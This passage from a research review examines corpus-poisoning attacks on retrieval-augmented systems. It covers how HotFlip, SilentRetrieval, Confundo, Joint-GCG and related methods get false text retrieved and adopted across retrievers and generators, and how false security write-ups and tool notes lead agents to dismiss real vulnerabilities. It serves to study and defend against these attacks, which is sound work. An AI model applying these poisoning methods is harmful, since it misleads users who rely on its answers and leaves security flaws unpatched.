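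Su and colleagues also found that Contriever was unusually easy to attack. They used HotFlip to build one passage per retriever from general-knowledge questions, then measured hit rates in samples of 10,000 documents. On Contriever, the hit rate was 91% for new questions of the same kind and 70% for financial ones. The corresponding rates were 66% and 4% on another retriever, ANCE, and 58% and 3% on the further-trained Contriever. The drop also depended on the subject, as the ANCE passage still reached 72% of questions from the website Quora. The 94.1% result for finance is real, but these differences are a reason not to treat it as typical of dense retrievers.

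Zhong and colleagues tested whether Contriever's results arose because the financial questions resembled the general ones. For each new question, they planted only the passage that best matched the most similar question in the design set. The hit rate fell from 94.1% to 74.5% for finance and from 76.1% to 25.2% for scientific papers. Many of the original hits had therefore come from passages built for quite different questions.

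Embedding length is a better explanation. Contriever ranks by dot product, so a passage with a very long embedding can score highly on any question whose embedding points even loosely in the same direction. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) reports an average length of 8.51 for passages built on Contriever, against 1.69 for normal ones. On Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted the attack better, the figures were 70.87 and 65.65. When Zhong and colleagues removed length from Contriever's scoring by using cosine similarity, the hit rate for general questions fell from 99.4% to zero.

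This also suggests why the passages worked on many subjects but only one retriever. They exploited a flaw in how Contriever scores text on any subject. A different model won't necessarily assign a long embedding to the same string of words.

### The same passages on other retrievers

Two groups repeated the test across retrievers in 2025. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 50 passages with each of three methods, using a dense retriever called GTR-base and a collection of about 3,600 medical documents. They then used the same passages against ANCE, BM25 and a version of DPR.

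Of the three methods, only HotFlip used the retriever's gradients. Vec2Text uses a model trained to turn embeddings back into text, which here converted the average embedding of a group of questions into a passage. Wang and colleagues' own method, DIGA, repeatedly recombines the best candidates and favours words that strongly affect the embedding. The table gives the top-20 hit rates.

| Method | GTR-base (used for the design) | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
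|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

HotFlip was the strongest method on the original retriever, GTR-base, but the only one with no effect on the others. To save time, Wang and colleagues ran its search for a tenth as many steps as Zhong's group did. The resulting passages were still retrieved for 71.2% of questions on GTR-base, so a failed search does not explain why they had no effect on the other retrievers. The small collection should also have helped the attacker, since each passage had few competitors.

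DIGA and Vec2Text kept some of their effect on ANCE and almost none on DPR. DIGA's hit rate on sparse retrievers was only 2.9%, or about nine of the 323 test questions, so Wang and colleagues overstate its transfer when they call it excellent. They reasonably explain those hits by noting that DIGA's passages tend to contain important words from the questions, and BM25 ranks passages by such matches.

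Neither DIGA nor Vec2Text did well when the subject changed but the retriever stayed the same. On GTR-base, passages built for one of three collections were never retrieved for more than 1.8% of the questions from another. Wang and colleagues did not include HotFlip in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Zhong's results comes from the method and how much from the retriever.

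Zhong and colleagues described transfer between models in only a few sentences. Li and colleagues tested it much more thoroughly. They built poisoned passages on each of seven dense retrievers and tried them on all the others, using both the original code and their own faster version. Most of the hit rates were 0.0%, with slight effects in a few cases, and the results on a second collection were similar.

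One result in the reproduction differed from the original study's. Zhong and colleagues reported that a single passage built directly on the further-trained Contriever reached 0.5% of general-knowledge questions. Using the same code, Li and colleagues got 48.4% with one passage and 96.0% with 50. They suspect a typing error in the original paper and asked about it, but got no reply.

Both versions of Contriever are easy to attack directly, so the target's resistance to attack cannot explain why passages built on one rarely work on the other. Under Demontis and colleagues' analysis, the more likely cause is poor alignment between the two models. None of the three retrieval studies measured this alignment.

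Retrievers built on large language models have since overtaken all of these on the main benchmarks. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* and again found direct transfer largely ineffective. The newer models were also more resistant than the older ones to passages designed for the model under attack.

### Two encoders and one odd passage

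An encoder, or embedding model, is trained to place a question close to passages that answer it, so two good encoders will usually both place a clear description of port scanning near a question about port scanning. They have had little or no training on strings of unrelated words, so one may place such a string near the question while the other does not.

In this invented example, the attacker has encoder A and the target system uses encoder B. The question's embedding is (2, 1) in A and (1, 2) in B. The coordinates have different meanings in the two encoders, so only scores from the same encoder can be compared.

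| Passage | Embedding in A | Score in A | Embedding in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant description | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 10 |
| Note on another subject | (1, 3) | 5 | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Odd passage built on A | (6, 5) | 17 | (5, −1) | 3 |

Both encoders give the relevant description twice the score of the unrelated note. Encoder A ranks the odd passage first, but encoder B ranks it last. If a system using encoder B retrieves two passages, the odd one never reaches the language model.

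Such a disagreement is likely because of how the attacker finds the odd passage. Su and colleagues calculate that a passage of 30 tokens, which are words or word fragments, has about $10^{135}$ possible versions. With so many versions, almost any encoder will score some of them far too high. The attacker searches for passages that A scores too high, and some of the results will come from errors specific to A. Encoder B also makes errors, but there is no particular reason to expect them on the same passages.

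Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation in their reproduction study. They suspect that HotFlip depends too heavily on the original retriever's gradients, and that other models represent individual tokens differently. The second point is less convincing for the two versions of Contriever, because one is a further-trained copy of the other and they probably still represent individual tokens quite similarly. The search fits a passage so closely to one version that small differences throughout the model may be enough to make the passage fail on the other.

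Retrieval is also a harder test of transfer than classification. In the experiments on handwritten digits, an altered image succeeded if the second model gave it any wrong label. A planted passage has to reach the top 20, which in the Wikipedia collection means outranking all but 19 of about 2.7 million passages. If a passage rose from the bottom of the ranking to 500th place on a new retriever, the attack would have partly transferred but would still count as a miss. The studies do not report the ranks of passages that missed the top 20, so they do not show how close those passages came.

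For a security team, these results are reassuring only if the attacker cannot obtain the retriever. Contriever, GTR-base and the embedding model in the device-security assistant are all free to download. An attacker who correctly guesses which one a system uses can design the passage on that model, so the attack does not need to transfer. The zeros also come mainly from one method. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports an average top-ten hit rate of 64.7% on five retrievers other than the one used for the design, and *VerTox* (2026) describes fluent text, developed against a single dense retriever, that also works on stronger retrievers of several types.

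## When poisoned text carries over to an unseen retriever

The passages that failed to transfer were strings of unrelated words, with each string meant to match many questions. Later attacks use readable text written for one known question, and several have worked on retrievers that weren't used to design them. Researchers give three explanations, each with some evidence: any good retriever ranks readable, relevant text highly; designing the text on several models at once makes it less dependent on the quirks of any one; and a surrogate fitted to the target's own results resembles the target more closely. But much of the reported transfer could also occur just because the text is about the question, and an attacker can write such text without a surrogate.

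### Text that suits any good retriever

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues behind the retrieval and generation conditions, has two versions. Both use a passage that supports the attacker's false answer. In the white-box version, the attacker can inspect the retriever and adjusts the text so that its embedding is closer to the question's. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever and adds the question to the text. According to *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning is that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. That is true for practically every retriever, dense or sparse, so the black-box version needs no surrogate and involves no transfer in the strict sense.

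Zou and colleagues reported a 97% attack success rate with five poisoned texts per question, counting any response that contained the false answer. *SilentRetrieval* repeated the attack with one text per question and reported a rate of 48.2%, counting only responses that a judge model found to endorse the false answer. The collection and the false answers also differed, so the stricter counting explains only part of the gap.

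*SilentRetrieval* introduces an attack that also relies on relevance but does not copy the question. It starts from the genuine passage that Contriever, the surrogate, ranks first for the question. An optimisation step changes some of the words to keep the passage near the top of the ranking after the false answer is added, with a limit on perplexity to keep it readable. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false answer.

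The main test used 3,452 general-knowledge questions, a collection of 361,000 passages and one poisoned text per question. The same texts then went into collections searched by five other retrievers. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, generated the answers. In the table, an attack counts as successful if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim.

| Retriever | Top-10 hit rate | Attack success rate |
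|---|---|---|
| Contriever (used for the design) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five unseen retrievers | 64.7% | 39.3% |

The texts kept about three quarters of their hit rate on retrievers that were not used to design them. Two of the five are commercial models whose internals an attacker cannot inspect. The texts reached the top ten for most questions even on ColBERTv2, which, unlike the others, keeps a separate embedding for each word or word fragment and matches them one by one.

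*SilentRetrieval* attributes the strong result on DPR to the similarity between DPR's architecture and Contriever's. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the two versions of Contriever in the earlier experiments share an architecture, yet passages built on one rarely worked on the other. A more likely reason is that the text is readable and on topic, and good retrievers tend to score such text similarly.

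However, the comparison with the 2023 result can't separate the effects of two changes, because the new texts are readable and each is also written for a single question. As a baseline, *SilentRetrieval* rebuilt the attack of Zhong and colleagues with one text per question, which produced unreadable texts with a 72.3% hit rate on Contriever. But the study tested only its own attack on the other five retrievers. Testing the baseline texts on them too would have shown whether readability matters for transfer when each text has only one question to match.

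### Designing on several models at once

An attacker who does not know which retriever the target uses can design poisoned text to work on several. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write poisoned text, rewarding it for text that three embedding models (BGE-small, Contriever and all-MiniLM-L6-v2) placed close to the question. The device-security assistant also uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The attacker in *Confundo* has no access to the target system, even to send it questions.

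For a poisoned text $p$, a question $q$ and a set of embedding models $\mathcal{E}$, this part of the reward is the average cosine similarity:

$$R(p, q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \cos\big(E(p), E(q)\big)$$

The earlier example with two encoders shows why averaging helps, although it used dot products. Encoder A gave the odd passage a score of 17 and encoder B gave it 3, while both gave the relevant description 10. An attacker who uses only A to design the text will prefer the odd passage. Averaged over A and B, the two passages tie at 10. If a third encoder gave the same scores as B, the odd passage's average would drop to 7.7 and the relevant description would score higher. As more models are added, one model's error has less effect on the average, while real relevance still raises the score in all of them. Averaging therefore depends on the models making different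 errors. Models with similar training may share some errors, and text that exploits a shared error could score well on all of them.

Hu and colleagues tested this by designing text on each of the three embedding models alone and then on all three together. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of questions the system answered with the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Text designed on a single model did better mainly against systems that used that model. Text designed on all three did better against each of those models and against three retrievers outside the set: the dense retriever e5-base-v2, BM25, and an open-source search engine that combines word matching with embeddings. The poisoned text reached the prompt almost every time with all six retrievers.

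This is the most direct evidence for using several surrogates, but it has limits. BM25 was not a completely new target, because the reward has a separate term for words shared with the question, which BM25 measures. The study's best-known results also provide little evidence about unseen retrievers. The 88% attack success rate in the main experiment is for a system that used BGE-small, one of the three models in the design.

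### Fitting the surrogate to the target

An attacker who can see which passages the target system retrieves for a set of questions can also use those results to train a surrogate to rank passages in a similar way.

Chen and colleagues tried this on systems that answer questions about controversial topics, such as whether to cut corporate income tax. To make answers lean towards one side, the attacker could add a short text to between three and ten documents that already took that side. Each topic had about 30 documents, and the system retrieved three passages per question, so a successful attack could supply every retrieved passage in the prompt.

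The surrogate was a published BERT model that other developers had trained to rank web-search results. The researchers used it to design the added text twice, once with the model unchanged and once after fitting it to the target's results. The next table compares the two versions on four target retrievers, averaged over the two sides of the debate. The first measure is the rise in the attacker's share of the top three passages, in percentage points. The second is the share of answers that the attack swayed, with Llama 3 8B as the generator.

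| Target retriever | Rise in top-three share, generic surrogate | Rise in top-three share, fitted surrogate | Answers swayed, generic surrogate | Answers swayed, fitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 29 | 37 | 41.7% | 53.3% |
| Co-Condenser | 14.5 | 22 | 21.7% | 38.3% |
| ANCE | 27 | 35.5 | 36.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 9 | 13.5 | 23.3% | 35.0% |

Fitting helped with every retriever and for both sides of the debate. Each test covered only 30 topics, and fitting gained between two and six of them, so the individual differences are small. Answers also vary by chance. When the researchers asked a clean system the same questions twice, Llama 3's opinion changed on two of the 30 topics (6.7%). But the ranking does not depend on what the generator writes, and fitting improved it in all eight comparisons.

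The generic surrogate achieved a little under three quarters of the fitted one's average effect on both measures, so most of the transfer required no information from the target. Even the fitted surrogates shared only 57% to 63% of their top ten results with the retrievers they imitated. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the newest of the four retrievers, was the hardest to influence with either surrogate, which fits the finding that retrievers built on large language models resist attack better.

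Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Saboteur*, give stronger evidence that the quality of the fit matters. Their attacker adds one document per question and may alter it only by replacing words with near-synonyms. In practice, this changed 3% to 5% of the words. They designed these changes on two surrogates for a system that used Co-Condenser. Both surrogates had learned from the target's results, but one was trained further to distinguish passages the target retrieved from those it nearly retrieved.

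| Type of question | Surrogate | Share of the target's top three that the surrogate matched | Altered document reached the target's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Coarsely fitted | 27% | 30% |
| Factual | Finely fitted | 59% | 65% |
| Opinion | Coarsely fitted | 48% | 36% |
| Opinion | Finely fitted | 88% | 79% |

On both types of question, roughly doubling the agreement between surrogate and target roughly doubled the attack's success. This fits the account by Demontis and colleagues, in which an attack carries over to the extent that the same changes matter in both models, although agreement on rankings is only an indirect sign of that. The experiment does not show how well a generic surrogate would have worked, because both surrogates had been given the target's results.

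The opinion figures also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Song and colleagues tried candidate documents in turn until one entered the top three. The 79% is therefore the share of questions for which at least one candidate worked. They tested 100 questions of each type.

The two studies assume much more access than Hu and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues' attacker can send the system any number of questions, get it to repeat the passages it retrieved, and alter documents in the knowledge base. Song and colleagues' attacker can read the knowledge base, add documents, and see which ones the system retrieves, but cannot change existing documents. Song and colleagues used the target's results for 6,837 questions in their first stage of fitting. Many assistants routinely show their sources, so an attacker may find the results easy to see, but it would be much harder to send thousands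 of unrelated questions to an organisation's internal security assistant unnoticed.

### How much of the transfer is plain relevance

A poisoned text can reach a new retriever's top results because its optimisation carried over or because the text is relevant to the question anyway. To distinguish these causes, a study needs a baseline of relevant text that was not optimised for retrieval. Five of the studies include something close to this baseline, but three of them report it only for a retriever used to design the poisoned text.

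| Study | Retriever tested | Measure | Relevant text without retrieval optimisation | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SilentRetrieval* | Contriever, used in design | Top-10 hit rate | 38.2% | 84.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | BGE-small, used in design | Top-3 hit rate | 66% | 100% |
| Joint-GCG | Contriever, used in design | Top-5 hit rate | 98% | 100% |
| Joint-GCG | BGE-base, used in design | Top-5 hit rate | 70% | 99% |
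| Chen and colleagues | Contriever, as target | Rise in top-three share, in points | 23.5 | 37 |
| Song and colleagues, factual | Co-Condenser, as target | Top-3 hit rate | 84% | 65% |
| Song and colleagues, opinion | Co-Condenser, as target | Top-3 hit rate | 88% | 79% |

The baselines vary because the unoptimised texts differ. In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised text for the retriever and the generator together, with full access to both. They started from PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, which contain the question. On questions from the web-search collection MS MARCO, Contriever ranked 98% of those texts in its top five before any optimisation, so optimisation could add at most two percentage points.

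Wang and colleagues describe their texts as highly transferable between retrievers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a text that includes the question would probably rank well on a second retriever even if the optimised part had no effect there. To show that the optimisation itself transfers, one would need to compare optimised and unoptimised versions of the text on the second retriever.

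In *SilentRetrieval*, optimisation appears to contribute much more. Adding the false sentence to the original passage without changing any other words gave a hit rate of 38.2% on Contriever, less than half that of the full attack. The study did not test this simpler version on the other five retrievers, so optimisation's contribution there is unknown. It would account for about 26 points of the 64.7% average if the simpler version's hit rate was also about 38%, but only about 5 points if those retrievers are less sensitive to the extra sentence and ranked the simpler version in the top ten 60% of the time.

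That test is also worth running because the optimisation can push text with no initial connection to the question up Contriever's ranking. When the search started from a random passage in the collection, the hit rate on Contriever fell by only 22 points, to about 63%. The optimisation may work by making the text relevant, which should transfer to other retrievers, or by exploiting Contriever's own errors, which should not. The published transfer figures cover only text that was relevant from the start.

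Hu and colleagues obtained their baseline by retraining their text-writing model without the reward for retrieval. The hit rate fell from 100% to 66%, which suggests that about two thirds of the texts would have been retrieved for their content alone. However, removing a different reward, the one for misleading the generator, cut the hit rate to 5%, even though that reward does not measure retrieval. The rewards interact during training, so the 34-point difference does not isolate the effect of optimising for retrieval.

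The two remaining studies measured the baseline on a target that was not used to design the attack, which is where the baseline is most useful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, passages that a language model wrote in support of one side raised that side's share of the top three results by 23.5 points. Optimising the text on a generic surrogate raised it by 29 points, and optimising on a fitted surrogate raised it by 37. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which includes the question in the text and uses no surrogate, raised it by 46.5. The comparison is not quite even, because PoisonedRAG adds whole new passages while the optimised attack adds a few words to existing ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that text from their attack ranks lower than an exact copy of the question.

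In Song and colleagues' study, a plain statement of the false answer reached the top three for 84% of factual questions, while the carefully altered documents did so for 65%. It was harder for the altered documents to reach the top three because the researchers chose documents that started outside it and allowed only near-synonym substitutions. Without changes, their hit rate would have been zero. The results show that optimisation on a surrogate can move a text up an unseen retriever's ranking, but that an attacker who is free to write anything can get a higher hit rate without optimisation.

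A surrogate is therefore mainly useful for getting text retrieved under constraints, such as keeping it close to a genuine document. Those constraints can be worth accepting because copied questions are conspicuous and plain statements are less persuasive. Once retrieved, Song and colleagues' plain statements changed 48% of the factual answers, compared with 69% for the altered documents.

This makes the 2023 result less reassuring for a security team. Keeping the choice of retriever secret does little to stop an attacker who knows what the system will be asked and writes a relevant page.

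### Why one question is easier than many

Unlike the 2023 attack, most of the attacks that transfer use a separate text for each question, and the researchers test each text on the question it was written for. This task is easier, and the geometry of embeddings explains much of the difference.

Suppose that $n$ questions have embeddings at right angles to one another, meaning that they have nothing in common. If one passage is to be equally close to all of them, the highest cosine similarity it can have with each is

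$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

That similarity is 1 for a single question, 0.71 for two, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. A genuine passage that answers one of the questions might have a similarity of 0.8 with it. On direction alone, the shared passage would lose to such passages even with two questions, and by a wide margin with a hundred. To rank highly, it must exploit a flaw in the scoring, such as Contriever's tendency to give long embeddings higher scores. A text written for one question can compete on meaning, which every retriever is trained to measure.

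Real questions overlap, so the penalty for targeting several with one text is smaller than the formula suggests. *SilentRetrieval* measured this penalty on Contriever with groups of related questions. The hit rate fell from 84.6% with one question per text to 76.3% with two and 58.4% with five. Zhong and colleagues' passages had to cover far more varied questions.

In *POISONCRAFT*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) attempted a broad attack that also transfers. Their attacker does not know the users' questions or even the subjects, but has full access to the surrogate retriever and a set of sample questions. The aim is to make the assistant recommend a malicious website while still answering correctly, and an attempt succeeds if the website appears in the response. Shao and colleagues report that the texts keep "some level of effectiveness" on other retrievers, including OpenAI's embedding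 model, a much more modest claim than those for attacks on known questions. The attack also needs far more text, with poisoned documents making up 0.5% of the knowledge base, or 5,000 in a store of one million.

An attacker who writes one text per question has to predict the questions. This is easier with the device-security assistant, whose queries are attack names from a short list, than with an assistant whose analysts type questions freely. In *SilentRetrieval*, 32.3% of the successful attacks failed when the user rephrased the question. The study examined 200 of these failures, and the most common cause, at 43.5%, was that the new wording changed which passages the system retrieved. Attackers can allow for some rephrasing. Hu and colleagues trained their model on several wordings of each question, and rephrasing reduced its attack success rate by only 7%.

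## From retrieved text to wrong security advice

A poisoned text that reaches the prompt can still fail, because the generator also has genuine passages and knowledge from its training to draw on. In the main test of *SilentRetrieval*, a poisoned text was among the generator's five passages for 76.8% of questions, but a judge model classified the answer as endorsing the false claim for only 57.5%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that when a poisoned text was retrieved, the answer endorsed the false claim about 75% of the time.

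The true share is probably lower than 57.5%, because some of those answers may have other causes. The judge model counted 21.3% of answers as endorsing the false claim even when the texts contained no false claim. About 18% of the attack's failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the generator relied on its training instead of the texts.

### Mentioning a false claim and endorsing it

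Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response quotes it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much difference this makes. They used the PoisonedRAG attack with one poisoned text per question and Llama 3 8B as the generator. They tested 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, and 100 from Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches.

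The attacker's false answer appeared in 60 responses on HotpotQA and 64 on Natural Questions. A judge model classified 35 responses on HotpotQA and 42 on Natural Questions as endorsing it. Even with a clean knowledge base, 17 HotpotQA responses contained the false answer, so the attack did not cause all 60.

In a check of 95 responses, the judge model gave a clear verdict on only 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched the human reviewers'. Its counts of endorsement are therefore approximate. Even so, the gap is more than 20 points on both collections, so a success rate based on matching words is likely to overstate how often a model was misled.

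### Transfer between generators

An attacker may optimise text for one generator when the target uses another. Wang and colleagues tested this with their *Joint-GCG* texts. The next table gives the share of web-search questions for which the response contained the false answer, with BGE-base as the retriever.

| Poisoned text | Llama 3 8B as generator | Qwen2 7B as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 31% | 27% |
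| Optimised on Llama 3 | 87% | 41% |
| Optimised on Qwen2 | 41% | 92% |

Text optimised on Llama 3 raised the success rate on Qwen2 by 14 points, compared with 65 for text optimised on Qwen2 itself. Text optimised on Qwen2 raised the rate on Llama 3 by 10 points, compared with 56 for text optimised on Llama 3 itself. About a fifth of the benefit carried over in each direction. On GPT-4o, a commercial model whose internals the attacker could not inspect, optimisation added only about 2 points, or two more successes in 100 questions, though Wang and colleagues call this a noticeable increase.

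The optimisation also depends on the passages that surround the poisoned text. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with an attacker who could not see what the target retrieves and had to optimise against invented passages. With BGE-base and Llama 3, the success rate fell from 87% to 41%, although the attacker still had full access to both models. The retriever also returned the poisoned text for 89% of questions instead of 99%, but that explains only a small part of the fall.

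Readable false claims transfer between generators much better. *SilentRetrieval* tested the same texts on four older generators and reported attack success rates of 57.5% on Llama 2 7B, 54.2% on Mistral 7B, 51.7% on GPT-3.5 and 48.6% on Qwen 7B. Llama 2 had written the false sentences, which may have given the attack a slight advantage on that model.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek chat model as a surrogate. The model wrote a false document for each question, and the attacker checked whether the same model gave the false answer after reading it. The paper then tested the documents on four other generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, counting an attack as successful if the answer adopted the false claim. Success rates were 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on web-search questions.

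Within each set of questions, the four generators differed by no more than six points. However, the knowledge bases were tiny, so few genuine passages competed with the false documents for retrieval. The Natural Questions knowledge base held at most 127 genuine passages, compared with about 2.7 million in the full collection. The DeepSeek model also judged the final answers. The results are better evidence that different small models accept the same false document than of how often the attack would work in a realistic system.

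As with retrievers, readable text carried over better than optimised strings, probably because any capable model can understand a plain false statement.

### Newer generators

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models, which know more, are better at resisting false claims. Dahal and Xiong found the false answer in 57 of 100 HotpotQA responses from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 60 from one with 8 billion.

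In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared eight generators under five published attacks, including their own. Each attack added one document and used no information about the target's models. They ran every attack on 100 questions from each of three collections, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without poisoning. An attack succeeded if the false answer appeared in the response. Each average below covers one generator's 15 published success rates.

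| Generator | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 41% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 47% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 40% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 25% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 29% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 34% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o in all 15 comparisons. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 in 14 and tied in the other, but its average was slightly worse than GPT-4o's. Some of these differences may reflect writing style, because a response that reports both the true and the false answer counts as a successful attack. Even so, switching to a newer model is not a reliable defence.

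The most successful attack also varied by generator. Zhurekbay and colleagues' own attack had the highest success rate on Mistral 7B for all three collections, between 86% and 94%, but it reached only 31% to 44% on GPT-5.5, where a different attack reached 69% to 91%. An attacker who picks a method by trying it on a small open model could therefore choose badly for the real target. A defender who tests only one attack could conclude that a system is safer than it is.

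### False write-ups and security agents

These experiments mostly used general-knowledge questions. In June 2026, Park and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to act on false security knowledge. They wrote the poisoned texts by hand, without a surrogate model, so the study measures how readily agents accept false text but not whether text optimised on one model works on another.

The main tests used 11 practice challenges, which are small programs with a deliberate flaw to find and exploit. Some of the flaws let an attacker run a script in another user's browser, make a server send requests for them, or exploit the timing of two operations. The challenges came from a Korean training site and little had been written about them in English, so the models probably had little prior knowledge of the solutions.

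For each challenge, the researchers wrote a false account of how to solve it. An attack counted as successful if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in that account. This is stricter than matching words, since an agent could repeat a false claim without acting on it.

In one set-up, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge's files, so the test did not involve retrieval. In another, they placed the write-up in a copy of the knowledge base, and the agent had to search for information and work on the challenge with its usual tools. They also withheld correct write-ups where necessary.

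Park and colleagues compared three model families on nine selected challenges under these conditions. Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges for which they report a result, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine, for a total of 23 adoptions in 23 runs. The same false text can therefore mislead models from three companies. But the challenges were not a random sample, and agents rejected some false claims elsewhere in the study, so the result does not show that agents accept every false claim when correct write-ups are missing.

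The errors took three forms:

- In four of the nine challenges, the agents dismissed a real flaw as harmless or impossible to exploit.
- In three, they accepted that there was a problem but pursued an attack that could not work.
- In two, they identified the right kind of flaw but used faulty reasoning to exploit it.

Dismissing a real flaw is the most worrying outcome for an assistant that advises on fixes. The agents in the study tried to break into programs, but a vulnerability checker that relied on the same claim could mark an affected program as safe. Its users might then leave the flaw unpatched. Park and colleagues did not test this, so the harm to an organisation is an inference.

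In the full set-up, many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved and read a false write-up and found stronger evidence against it. In the successful cases, false write-ups ranked at or near the top of the retrieved results. In one of these cases, the false claim concerned a component outside the program. Nothing in the challenge's files contradicted the claim, and the agent adopted it.

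### Claims the agent can and cannot check

To explain why some false claims succeeded, Park and colleagues sorted them by the evidence available to the agent. Let $S$ be the files and other material in front of the agent, and $K$ the knowledge in its model. The level of a claim $c$ is

$$
L(c;S,K)=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } S \text{ is enough to check } c\\
2 & \text{if } S \text{ is not enough, but } K \text{ is}\\
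3 & \text{if neither is enough}
\end{cases}
$$

A claim that a program checks password length is at level 1 if the agent has the code that would perform the check. A claim about a well-known library may be at level 2, because the model has learned how the library behaves. A claim about how a particular operating system version handles a request may be at level 3, because the answer appears only when the software runs.

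| Level | Where the evidence is | Adoption reported by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the code or configuration at hand | Near zero |
| 2 | In the model's knowledge | Depends on the model |
| 3 | In the behaviour of running software | Nearly always |

The account also explains why better models resist some claims but not others. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected several claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted, presumably because it knew more about the software involved. But a better model can still be misled about a fact that it has never seen and cannot work out from the files.

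The small fall in the threat analyser's scores fits this pattern too, since port scanning is a standard topic.

Park and colleagues then tested Opus 4.6 on 11 severe real-world vulnerabilities. Three were well-documented flaws in the build server Jenkins, the logging library Log4j and the programming framework Spring. The agent rejected the false claims about all three. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended, and the agent adopted the false claim for seven of them. Those seven affected widely used software, including Microsoft SharePoint, OpenSSL and Oracle's business suite.

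These results support the idea that public documentation protects an agent, but the samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval for the adoption rate is 0% to 56% for the well-documented vulnerabilities and 53% to 98% for the newer ones. The paper does not state how many runs each result is based on. The two groups also differ in more than their documentation, since each vulnerability had its own false claim.

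The real vulnerabilities are a weaker test of the three levels, because Park and colleagues assigned those levels partly from what the agent did. They placed the seven claims the agent adopted at level 3, where the account predicts adoption, so the perfect match partly results from how they assigned the levels.

The eighth newer flaw was in the database Redis. An earlier model had adopted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected the claim and cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts. Park and colleagues therefore placed the claim at level 2. Their explanation is sensible, but they gave it after seeing the result. If they had put all claims about newly disclosed flaws at level 3 in advance, their prediction for Redis would have been wrong.

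A claim's level can also change with the set-up. All three model families adopted a false claim about the database SQLite in one practice challenge, but in the full set-up, the agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. The formula allows for this because $S$ changes when the agent reads more files. Assigning a level therefore requires knowing both the claim and what the agent will look at.

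A stronger test would have independent reviewers assign the levels before any agent sees the claims, and would run the same claim with and without the evidence that contradicts it. The comparison between code and no code in the practice challenges partly does this, but too few cases are described in detail to show how well the levels predict new results.

For some claims, level 3 reflects a limit of the tested agents rather than of the evidence. None of the agents tried to identify a component's exact version or test how it behaved, even though they had tools. An agent that did so could move some claims to level 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may shift as agents get better at this kind of checking.

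### Whether agents check what they can

An agent can fail to use evidence it has been given, even at Level 1, which should be the safest. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this directly in *Trusting the Tool*. They asked 11 model configurations from four companies to decide whether C or C++ functions contained a vulnerability, and added notes like those a program-analysis tool produces.

Some notes contained a false claim that the code made a safety check, and others a false claim that a check was missing. Anyone who read the function could refute either claim. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the difference in results should come from whether the notes were true, not from their presence.

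On 83 vulnerable functions, one DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when the notes falsely assured it that the code was safe. With the false assurances, it judged ten functions safe that it had previously flagged, and flagged one that it had previously judged safe. Of seven further models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max, four had detection rates that fell by 13 to 19 percentage points. Two other configurations lost almost nothing or improved slightly. They called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained, so they rarely accepted an assurance but also raised many false alarms.

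False alarms instead raised the same DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions, from 67% with true notes to 79%. Liu and Gao found that a warning made the model look for the supposedly missing check, which it often found. An assurance did less to prompt that search.

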